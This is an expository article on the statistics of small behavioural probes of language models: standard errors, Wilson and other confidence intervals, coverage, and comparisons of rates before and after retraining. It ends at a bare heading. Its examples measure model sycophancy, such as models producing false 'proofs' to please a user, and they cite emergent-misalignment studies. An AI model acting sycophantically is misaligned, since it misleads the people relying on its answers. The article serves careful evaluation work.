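# Statistical power of small behavioural probes of language models

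## What a behavioural probe measures and why its result varies

A behavioural probe is a set of prompts used to measure how often a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, shows one defined behaviour. Examples are refusing a request and sycophancy, which means siding with the user whether or not the user is right. A judge, either a person or a second language model, decides whether each answer shows the behaviour. Each yes-or-no verdict is called a judgment. An arm is all the judgments made under a single condition, such as one version of the model or one system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text). An arm's rate is the share of its judgments that are "yes".

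Testers mostly use probes to compare arms, such as a model before and after retraining. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 300 answers (10%) before retraining and 42 of 300 (14%) after. The base rate is 10%, and the rise is 4 percentage points in absolute terms, or 40% in relative terms. The 12 extra flagged answers could come from a real change in the model or from luck.

These figures are invented, but a base rate near 10% is realistic. In a passage Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships.

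A rate also depends on the cutoffs testers use to classify answers. These cutoffs vary in studies of emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning (further training) on narrow data. In *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in misalignment research, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses the same alignment cutoff but requires a coherence score of at least 70, so an answer with a coherence score of 60 could count only in the first study. The rate also depends on which answers are included in the denominator. In *Position*, one fine-tuned model produced 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 were misaligned, which is 5.9% of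 the coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers.

Some studies do not reduce scores to yes or no. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) graded sycophancy from 0 to 15 in *Ask Don't Tell*. The arithmetic for rates does not apply directly to averages of such grades.

### Where the variation comes from

Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as causes of this variation. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing evaluations, opens with a warning that the results of two runs of one model can differ by more than the gap a study reports between two different models.

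The choice of prompts is the other big source of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and splits the variance of the result into a part due to that sampling and a part due to the randomness of the answers. The 10% arm, with one answer per prompt, has two extreme versions. If each of the 300 prompts has a 10% chance of getting a flagged answer, a second run on the same prompts might give 26 flags, or 35. If 30 of the prompts always get a flagged answer and the other 270 never do, a second run on the same prompts gives exactly 30 again. If each run uses a new random set of prompts, the rate varies equally in both cases.

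Which variation matters depends on what the testers want to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a test from performance across the broader universe of similar questions. People who run behavioural probes nearly always want to measure the second. For example, they want to know how sycophantic a model is in general, not just on 300 particular prompts. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) measures refusal on 100 harmful prompts, with the model always taking its most probable next word. A rerun should therefore return nearly the same answers, but that doesn't show how the model would respond to another hundred prompts. Miller's population is an idealisation, since most testers write or collect their prompts rather than draw them at random.

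### The binomial model

The simplest description of an arm is the binomial model. It has *n* independent judgments, each with the same chance *p* of being "yes". The probability of exactly *k* "yes" judgments is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the bracket counts the ways of choosing which *k* of the *n* judgments are the positive ones.

The spread follows in a few steps. Score a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. A single judgment then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent quantities add, so the count of "yes" judgments has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The rate is the count divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*², leaving *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one:

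SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With *n* = 300 and *p* = 10%, the standard error is √(0.09/300) = 0.0173, or about 1.7 percentage points. At *p* = 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, it is about 2.9 points. Testers don't know *p*, so they use the observed rate instead.

For counts of this size the binomial distribution is close to the bell-shaped normal curve, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A model whose true rate is 10% will therefore produce 20 to 40 flags in most probes of 300. The 42 in the running example lies just outside that range, but this is not enough to establish a change, because the baseline count of 30 is also a single result that varies about as much. The true base rate could easily be 11% or 12%.

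| Judgments in the arm | Standard error at 10% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,200 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many judgments. An error of 1.7 points with 300 judgments falls to 0.9 with 1,200. There is no natural threshold at which a sample becomes big enough. With 250 items the standard error can still be 3.2 points, which is fine for detecting a gap of 30 points but poor for a gap of 4, and statistical significance applies only to a particular comparison. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) found that accuracy settled down as test items were added. It concluded that 250 or more are sufficient for reliable results, and called its own results statistically significant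 because it had used 500 per language, but neither conclusion follows.

### Tests, errors and intervals

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the retraining did not change the behaviour and both arms have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. For 30 and 42 flags out of 300, the usual calculation gives about 0.13, so if the retraining changed nothing, about 13% of pairs of arms would still differ by 4 points or more. The p-value is not the probability that nothing changed, though people often read it that way, because the calculation assumes that nothing changed.

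The significance level is the p-value threshold that the testers set before the test, conventionally 0.05. A result is called "statistically significant" if its p-value is below this threshold, so a result with a p-value of 0.13 is not significant.

The testers commit a type I error, or false positive, if they announce a shift when the true rate has not changed. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in about 5% of comparisons where the rate is the same before and after. They commit a type II error, or false negative, if the true rate rose from 10% to 14% but their test result is non-significant. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error when a true difference of a stated size exists. For true rates of 10% and 14% with 300 judgments in each arm, power is only about one in three, so the test would usually miss a real shift of this size.

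A confidence interval expresses uncertainty in the same units as the rate. The textbook 95% interval, which Miller recommends for large tests, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 30 of 300, it runs from 6.6% to 13.4%. If testers repeated the whole probe many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that this one interval has a 95% probability of containing it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small test sets, that this interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the data were collected.

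If a probe is repeated at the same size, the second rate falls inside the first probe's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time, because the second result varies as much as the first.

### Two published probes

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured sycophancy in mathematics. They had a language model alter problems from 2025 competitions into 504 plausible but false theorems, then asked ten models to prove them. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a "proof". They judged each answer by majority vote over three calls to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic answers, 29.0%. The paper reports rates without counts, but if GPT-5 gave one answer per theorem, this is 146 of 504, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

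The comparison closest to the running example comes from Petrov and colleagues' attempt to reduce sycophancy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of non-sycophantic answers, and its sycophancy rate fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, or from about 280 to about 257 of 504. They called the improvement modest, but each rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 4.6-point drop may not reflect a real improvement.

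In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether a model's ethical advice changes with the wording of the question. They wrote 14 dilemmas, each with a proposed decision in four framings, such as "they should do it" and "they should not do it", and asked 23 models to agree or disagree. Disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action. Each model answered each version 30 times, so each framing gives an arm of 420 judgments per model, minus any answers the software could not parse. Averaged over eight small open-source models, the endorsement rate was 29% under "should" and 80% under "should not". A single model with those rates would endorse the action about 122 and 336 times out of 420. For the seven Chinese commercial models, the average went from 31% to 27%. That shift is as small as the one in the running example, but an average over seven models is based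 on far more than 420 answers.

Sizes like these are common because every part of a probe takes work or money, and the prompts can take the most. Petrov and colleagues began with more than 600 competition problems, and a medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad checked every altered one, rewording some and discarding those that were meaningless or too easy to see through. Checking four times as many problems would take four times the labour. Outside behavioural testing, Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated 2 million dollars. They observe that specialised tests often hold only tens to hundreds of items per task.

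In Elkins and Chun's design, sampling one more answer per version takes 14 × 4 × 23 = 1,288 more model calls. Large test suites cost even more to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites more than 10,000 dollars in fees to run a single model through HELM, a broad collection of tests. Judging the answers is now often cheaper than collecting them, unless humans do the judging. The judge that Petrov and colleagues chose cost 2.67 dollars for 250 answers, about a cent each, and Elkins and Chun needed no separate judge because their software read the decision from the model's reply.

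A small sample per version can also be reasonable. Elkins and Chun chose 30 answers per version because they calculated that this would give 80% power to detect differences of 30 points or more, and many of the differences they found were larger. A probe of that size has too little power to reliably detect a 4-point difference.

Both probes also depart from the assumptions of the binomial model. The model assumes that judgments are independent, but Elkins and Chun's 420 answers per arm come from only 14 dilemmas, and the thirty answers to one dilemma will tend to agree. It also assumes that every judgment has the same chance of being "yes", but GPT-5 was sycophantic on 38.9% of the 321 proof-style problems in BrokenMath and, by subtraction, on only about 12% of the 183 problems with a definite final answer. Finally, it assumes that each verdict is correct, but the BrokenMath judge matched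 human labels on 95% of the answers in a validation set.

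## The confidence interval for a single rate

Statisticians call the textbook interval from the previous section the Wald interval. It can be inaccurate because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. For 30 flags in 300 answers, this matters little. For 0 flags in 300, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though a model that sometimes shows the behaviour can still give 300 answers without a flag.

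E. B. Wilson published an alternative interval in 1927 that avoids this problem. It needs no more data and only slightly more arithmetic, and it is the best default for a behavioural probe.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

Suppose the judge flags a share *p̂* ("p-hat") of *n* answers. Pick any candidate value *p* for the true rate. If the candidate were correct, observed rates would scatter around it with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The score test counts how many of these standard errors lie between the observed rate and the candidate. It rejects the candidate if the number exceeds *z*, which is 1.96 for a significance level of 0.05. A candidate therefore survives if

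|p̂ − p| / √( p(1 − p)/n ) ≤ z

The Wilson interval is the set of all candidates that survive. To find its two ends, square both sides and move the standard error to the right:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying by *n* and collecting the powers of *p* gives a quadratic inequality:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a U-shaped curve in *p*, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives them:

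p = [ 2np̂ + z² ± z√( 4np̂(1 − p̂) + z² ) ] / [ 2(n + z²) ]

The terms before the ± sign give the centre of the interval and the term after it gives the half-width. Writing *x* for the number of flags, *np̂*, these simplify to

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z√( np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) / (n + z²)

Since z² is 3.84, the centre of the interval is the rate the tester would have seen with 1.92 extra "yes" judgments and 1.92 extra "no" judgments. These extra judgments move the centre slightly towards 50%, and the shift shrinks as *n* grows.

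For 30 flags in 300, the centre is 31.92/303.84, or 10.5%. The half-width is 1.96 × √27.96 / 303.84, or 3.4 points, so the interval runs from 7.1% to 13.9%. The Wald interval runs from 6.6% to 13.4%. For 42 flags in 300, the Wilson interval is 10.5% to 18.4% and the Wald interval is 10.1% to 17.9%. (The intervals for the two arms overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the rate changed, which needs an interval for the difference.)

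The Wilson interval for 30 flags extends 3.9 points above the observed rate of 10% but only 2.9 points below it, because the standard error grows as the rate approaches 50%. The standard error would be 2.0 points if the true rate were 13.9% and 1.5 points if it were 7.1%. In both cases, the observed rate would be about two standard errors from the true rate, the most the interval allows. The Wald interval uses a standard error of 1.7 points on both sides, so for rates below 50% it sits a little too low.

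With 300 judgments and a rate like this, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by about half a point. The choice matters more with a smaller sample. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives an example of a classifier whose recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 88%. The Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, which fits a sample of about 300 cases. With only 30 cases, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

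### Other intervals

The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut to nearly the same result. The tester adds two "yes" and two "no" judgments to the data and then computes a Wald interval. In the running example, 30 of 300 becomes 32 of 304, which gives an interval of 7.1% to 14.0%. Its centre is almost exactly that of the Wilson interval because z²/2 is close to 2. The general form, which adds z²/2 judgments of each kind instead of 2, always contains the Wilson interval.

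The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial distribution directly instead of the normal curve. In the running example, its lower end, 6.8%, is the true rate at which 30 or more flags would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end, 14.0%, is the rate at which 30 or fewer would. Its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate, is never below 95%. But coverage is often well above 95%, and the interval is then wider than it needs to be.

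A Bayesian interval expresses the assumption about plausible rates as a distribution called the prior. The usual choice for a rate is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally plausible. After *x* flags in *n* answers, it becomes the posterior distribution Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). Here that is Beta(31, 271), and its middle 95% runs from 7.1% to 13.9%. The flat prior has the weight of two extra judgments, so it has little effect beside 300 real ones. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), has the weight of one and gives 7.0% to 13.8%.

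| Method | 30 of 300 | 3 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 6.6% to 13.4% | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 7.1% to 13.9% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Agresti–Coull | 7.1% to 14.0% | 0.2% to 3.1% | −0.3% to 1.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.8% to 14.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 7.1% to 13.9% | 0.4% to 2.9% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

For 300 judgments, the Wald interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, when there are one, two or three flags.

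### Zero flags

Testers of rare behaviours often get no flags at all. The useful question is then how high the true rate could be. If it is *p*, the probability of 300 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate after *n* clean answers is about 3/*n*, or 1% when *n* is 300. A true rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The exact limit is the rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

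When a behaviour appears in none of 300 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% error allowance on the upper side. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or about 1.2%. Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/303.84, or about 1.3%. The three limits are roughly 3/n, 3.7/n and 3.8/n. All three are valid, but a tester who reports "below 1%" should say that the limit is one-sided.

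So 300 clean answers are compatible with a model that shows the behaviour about once in 100 answers. A tester needs 3,000 clean answers to bring the rule-of-three limit down to 0.1%.

The choice of prior matters most when the observed count is zero. For 0 of 300, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 0.8%, a third lower than the flat prior's 1.2%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) considered the Jeffreys limit too low in this case and recommended a modified interval that uses the Clopper–Pearson limit instead.

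The flat prior has the opposite problem, because its interval excludes zero even after a clean run. The interval covers the middle 95% of the posterior, which leaves out the lowest 2.5%, so it starts at 0.01%. If the true rate is one in 100,000, no possible result of a 300-judgment probe gives an interval that contains it. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) criticises Bayesian intervals because their coverage is zero for some combinations of sample size and true rate. A tester can avoid the problem by starting the interval at zero whenever there are no flags.

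### Why coverage jumps

Brown and colleagues calculated how often the 95% Wald interval contains the true rate, and found that this coverage varies erratically. With 100 judgments, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

The jump occurs because the number of flags is a whole number. A probe of 100 judgments has only 101 possible results, each with its own fixed interval. Coverage is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain the true rate. With 6 flags in 100, the Wald interval ends at 10.65%, so it contains a true rate of 10.6% but not 10.7%. About 4% of probes at these rates give 6 flags, so coverage drops by about 4 percentage points between them.

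The same thing happens when the sample size changes. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 judgments and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the Wald interval for a single flag is just above 0.5% with 591 judgments and just below it with 592. A single flag is one of the likelier results at this rate, so one extra judgment lowers coverage by 15 points. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 judgments and falls again, to 85.2%, at 954.

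A larger sample doesn't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage, even for rates well away from zero. For a true rate of 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 judgments and 92.8% with 98. For a true rate of 50%, coverage is about 95% with 17 judgments and 92% with 40.

Brown and colleagues also examined the conditions that 11 popular textbooks set for using the Wald interval. A typical condition is that the expected numbers of "yes" and "no" judgments must both be at least 5, or at least 10. A sample of 40 judgments at a 50% rate meets either version, with 20 expected of each, but the interval's coverage is still below the nominal level. Even in very large samples, the Wald interval's coverage can be as low as 87.0% when the expected number of "yes" judgments is at least 5, and 90.5% when it is at least 10. The corresponding minimums for the Wilson interval are 93.6% and 93.8%.

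The coverage of all these methods jumps as the true rate changes, because the observed counts are always whole numbers. The Wilson interval's coverage moves up and down around 95%, while the Wald interval's is mostly below it. The two intervals have almost the same length when averaged over all true rates, so Wilson's better coverage doesn't come from being wider. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, add that the Wilson interval is shorter except when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval fails because it is too short.

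The 2001 paper recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples it recommends Agresti–Coull, mainly because the formula is simple enough to teach. That advantage matters less to a tester with statistical software, and the Agresti–Coull interval has the drawback of extending below zero when there are no flags, as the table above shows. The paper calls Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" except where a tester must guarantee at least 95% coverage.

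### The dispute over language-model evaluations

Miller bases his recommendation of the Wald interval on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a roughly normal curve. He says the theorem applies to any evaluation with "a large number of questions" but names no minimum. His invented examples use tests such as MATH (5,000 mathematics questions) and HumanEval (164 programming questions).

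In their position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to this advice for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 judgments) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. They ran this experiment five times with different random seeds, using 80,000 datasets each time. The 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 judgments, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size.

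The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian interval because it drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the interval used as its prior. When the two match, a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95% by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, the last of which is close to the running example. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in the smallest samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results don't depend on such a match.

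An average over all true rates also doesn't show at which rates the interval fails, and the single-rate simulation stopped at 100 judgments. For 300 judgments, the coverage at any true rate is easy to calculate exactly. The method, also used by Brown and colleagues, is to add up the binomial probabilities of all the results whose intervals contain the true rate.

| True rate | Wald coverage, 300 judgments | Wilson coverage, 300 judgments |
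|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 94% | 96% |
| 5% | 93% | 95% |
| 1% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.05% | 14% | 86% |

For true rates of 10% to 50%, Miller's recommendation does little harm. In the running example, the Wald and Wilson intervals lead to the same conclusions. The recommendation also does little harm in his HumanEval example, where about 137 of 164 answers are correct. The Wald interval there is 77.9% to 89.2%, and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%.

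At a true rate of 1%, the objection is right even with 300 judgments. The expected number of flags is 3, about the same as with 592 judgments at a rate of 0.5%, and coverage drops sharply for the same reason. A probe with one flag has a Wald interval that ends at 0.99%, just below the true rate, and a probe with no flags has an interval of zero width. About 20% of probes give one of these two results, and their intervals miss the true rate. The expected number of flags therefore matters at least as much as the number of judgments. The same applies when the rate is near 100% and "no" judgments are scarce, as in a probe of a model that refuses nearly every harmful request.

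The last row of the table shows that the Wilson interval has a weakness too. With a true rate of one in 2,000, most probes of 300 have no flags, and the interval of 0% to 1.3% then contains the true rate. With one flag, the interval starts at 0.06% and misses the true rate of 0.05%. Brown and colleagues showed that, however large the sample is, coverage drops to about 84% at some true rate near zero, and that this rate moves closer to zero as the sample grows. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that operate computers, recommends the Wilson interval because the Wald interval has zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. That is a good reason, but the paper goes too far in claiming that coverage stays close to 95% with as few as three runs and success rates near 0 or 1.

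The errors can also be lopsided. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) remarks that Wilson's coverage looks better when the two ends of the interval are assessed together than when they are assessed separately. At a true rate of 1% with 300 judgments, every miss comes from a probe with seven or more flags, whose interval lies entirely above the true rate, so the upper limit is never too low. These errors are safer for a tester who wants to show that a harmful behaviour is rare. A tester who wants to prove that the behaviour occurs at some minimum rate should use the Clopper–Pearson lower limit instead.

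Bowyer and colleagues accept that methods based on the central limit theorem are usually adequate when their assumptions hold. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is large enough. The Wilson interval, for example, takes one line of code in the Python library SciPy. The argument is convincing, because a tester who always computes Wilson intervals loses nothing when the rate is 10% and avoids a serious error when it is 1%.

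Some testers use the bootstrap instead. They draw many new samples of 300 from their 300 judgments, with repeats allowed, and see how much the rate varies. If all 300 judgments are "no", every new sample will also be all "no", so the interval again has zero width. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage was too low in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

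Miller and Arawjo disagree on the smaller question of what to publish. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets next to each rate, along with the number of questions. Arawjo prefers confidence intervals, because a standard error encourages readers to assume a normal distribution. For yes-or-no judgments, it is best to publish the counts as well, such as 30 flags in 300 answers, so that readers can compute whichever interval they prefer.

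Confidence intervals based on the binomial model, including Wald and Wilson, are usually too narrow when many judgments share a prompt or scenario, so switching from Wald to Wilson doesn't fix the problem.

### A check on real data

Simulations use invented models whose true rates are known. A real model's true rate is unknown, but testers can estimate it closely with a much larger test, then check whether the small test's interval contains that estimate.

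McDonald and Emami (2026), in *WordPolo*, did this for a word-guessing game. The player has at most 100 guesses to find a secret word, and learns after each one how close it was in meaning. The game measures ability rather than behaviour, but each puzzle ends as solved or unsolved, so the arithmetic is the same. Four language models played all 1,500 puzzles. The paper also reports their results separately for 50 puzzles selected for comparison with human players.

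| Model | Solved, 50 puzzles | 95% Wilson interval | Solved, 1,500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 29% to 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 2% to 16% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | 8% to 29% | 16% |
| Qwen 3, reasoning switched off | 36% | 24% to 50% | 18% |

The interval contained the result from the larger set for three of the four models. McDonald and Emami took this to suggest that the 50 puzzles were generally representative. This is weak evidence, because intervals this wide (GPT-4.1's spans 27 points) would contain the larger set's result even if the small set were noticeably easier or harder.

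The failure is more informative. There is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one of four 95% intervals will miss by chance, but a miss this large is much rarer. If Qwen 3's true solve rate was 18%, it would solve 18 or more of 50 randomly chosen puzzles only about once in 500 attempts.

McDonald and Emami chose the 50 puzzles by hand rather than at random, with ten in each of five groups: people, organisms, locations, objects and abstract concepts. Many of the secret words are everyday words, such as *teacher*, *banana*, *piano* and *park*, and they may have been easier to reach than the words in the full collection, which came from an archive of past puzzles and a crossword dataset. None of the four models did worse on the selected puzzles than on the full set. Qwen 3 may have benefited more than the others, though the results can't confirm that.

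A confidence interval accounts for random variation between samples but not for a selection that favours certain items, so the miss is not evidence against Wilson's formula. The same data show the formula working at the extremes. One human player solved all 50 puzzles, and a program that guessed at random solved none. Their Wilson intervals are 93% to 100% and 0% to 7%, whereas both Wald intervals would have zero width.

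Testers who write their own prompts for a behavioural probe are in the same position as McDonald and Emami. If they choose the 300 prompts that seem most likely to provoke sycophancy, the interval of 7.1% to 13.9% applies to prompts of that kind, and the rate in ordinary use could be well below it. Drawing the 300 prompts at random from a larger existing collection takes no extra work and gives an interval that applies to the whole collection.

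## The confidence interval for the difference between two rates

Testers who compare a model before and after retraining want a confidence interval for the change in rate. In the running example, the number of flagged answers rises from 30 to 42 out of 300, an observed increase of 4 percentage points. If the 95% interval for that increase contains zero, the data are compatible with no change.

### Why a difference is noisier than either rate

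Each arm's observed rate misses its true rate by some random error. Call the errors *e*₁ (before) and *e*₂ (after). The observed difference then misses the true difference by *e*₂ − *e*₁, and the square of this is

(e₂ − e₁)² = e₂² + e₁² − 2e₁e₂

Over many repeated probes, the first two terms average out to the variances of the two rates. The last term averages to zero if the arms are independent, because the error in one arm then carries no information about the error in the other. The variances therefore add, even though the rates are subtracted:

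SE of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between two rates is √2, or about 1.4, times the standard error of one rate when the arms are equal in size and have similar rates. With 300 judgments in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference has a half-width of 4.8 percentage points if both rates are near 10% and 8.0 points if both are near 50%. The corresponding half-widths for a single arm are 3.4 and 5.7 points.

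In the running example, the standard error is √(0.000300 + 0.000401), or 2.65 points, so the Wald interval for the difference is 4 ± 5.2 points, or −1.2 to +9.2. This interval includes zero. The attempt to make Qwen3-4B less sycophantic, described in the first section, used more data, but the interval for its 4.6-point fall also includes zero, running from −10.7 to +1.6 points.

Both calculations treat the arms as independent. If both versions of a model answer the same prompts, their errors are usually correlated and the last term doesn't vanish. Bowyer and colleagues point out that positive correlation makes the comparison more precise, while negative correlation can make it less so. (A later section deals with shared prompts.)

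### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Data analysts often compare two rates by checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap, as Schenker and Gentleman (2001) observe in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls this shortcut an "overlap myth".

Suppose 30 of 300 answers are flagged before retraining and 48 of 300 after. The Wilson intervals, 7.1% to 13.9% and 12.3% to 20.6%, overlap. But the interval for the difference, by Newcombe's method below, is +0.6 to +11.4 points, which excludes zero, so the rise is significant.

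The shortcut of checking whether the two intervals overlap fails because it adds their half-widths. If each rate has standard error *s*, the intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than 1.96*s* + 1.96*s*, or 3.92*s*. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so a difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41*s*, or 2.77*s*. Adding the half-widths amounts to assuming that both arms have unusually large errors in opposite directions at once, which rarely happens.

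With 30 flags in the first arm, Newcombe's interval excludes zero once the second arm has 47 flags, but the two arms' Wilson intervals overlap until the second has 54. A tester who waits for the Wilson intervals to separate would detect a true rise from 10% to 14% about one time in ten, while a proper test would detect it one time in three.

Two 95% intervals that don't overlap do show a significant difference, as MRC CBU's *A note on confidence intervals and statistical significance* explains, but intervals that overlap can show one too. By the rule of thumb in Cumming's (2008) *Inference by eye*, the p-value is about 0.01 when the intervals around two independent means just touch, and about 0.05 when they overlap by about a quarter of one interval's full width.

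Corotto recommends plotting shorter error bars, for which the overlap rule holds. For two arms with similar standard errors, each bar should extend 1.39 standard errors (1.96/√2) on either side of the rate. In the running example, the bars are 7.6% to 12.4% and 11.2% to 16.8%. They overlap, and the difference is not significant.

### Newcombe's method

In 1998 the statistician R. G. Newcombe published a way of combining two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference. Call the Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁ for the first arm and *l*₂ and *u*₂ for the second, and let *d* be the observed difference, p̂₂ − p̂₁. Then

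lower limit = d − √( (p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)² )

upper limit = d + √( (u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)² )

The lower limit uses *l*₂ and *u*₁ because the true change is smallest when the later rate is lower than it looks and the earlier rate is higher. For the running example, in percentage points:

1. The Wilson intervals are 7.09 to 13.92 before and 10.53 to 18.38 after.
2. For the lower limit, the distances are 14 − 10.53 = 3.47 and 13.92 − 10 = 3.92. The root of the sum of their squares is 5.24, so the limit is 4 − 5.24 = −1.2.
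3. For the upper limit, the distances are 18.38 − 14 = 4.38 and 10 − 7.09 = 2.91. The root is 5.26, so the limit is 4 + 5.26 = +9.3.

The 95% interval is −1.2 to +9.3 points. The retraining might have lowered the rate by a point or nearly doubled it.

Squaring the distances and adding them is the same step as adding the variances. *Confidence intervals*, an online statistics appendix, notes that using Wald limits instead of Wilson limits in the formula gives the Wald interval for the difference. With Wilson limits, each distance is 1.96 standard errors calculated at the limit itself, so the interval can be lopsided, and an arm with no flags still adds to its width.

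Newcombe tested this method against ten others. The simplest methods had poor coverage and sometimes gave absurd intervals. Two existing methods, which test every candidate difference as Wilson's method tests every candidate rate, performed well but required a computer program. A second new method, based on likelihoods, had the best coverage but was difficult to calculate for large samples. The Wilson combination also performed well and was easy to compute at any sample size. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions* (Peer and Azriel, 2023) lists Newcombe's criteria as average coverage, minimum coverage and the percentage of intervals that missed the true difference.

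Newcombe's comparison provides little direct evidence about probes of 300. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, he mainly studied samples of 5 to 50 and included none of the exact methods, which guarantee at least 95% coverage. In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) calculated coverage exactly and found that the Wald interval generally needs about 100 observations in each group for coverage close to 95%. Newcombe's interval has acceptable coverage from 40 per group, even when both rates are close to 0% or 100%.

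### Two alternatives

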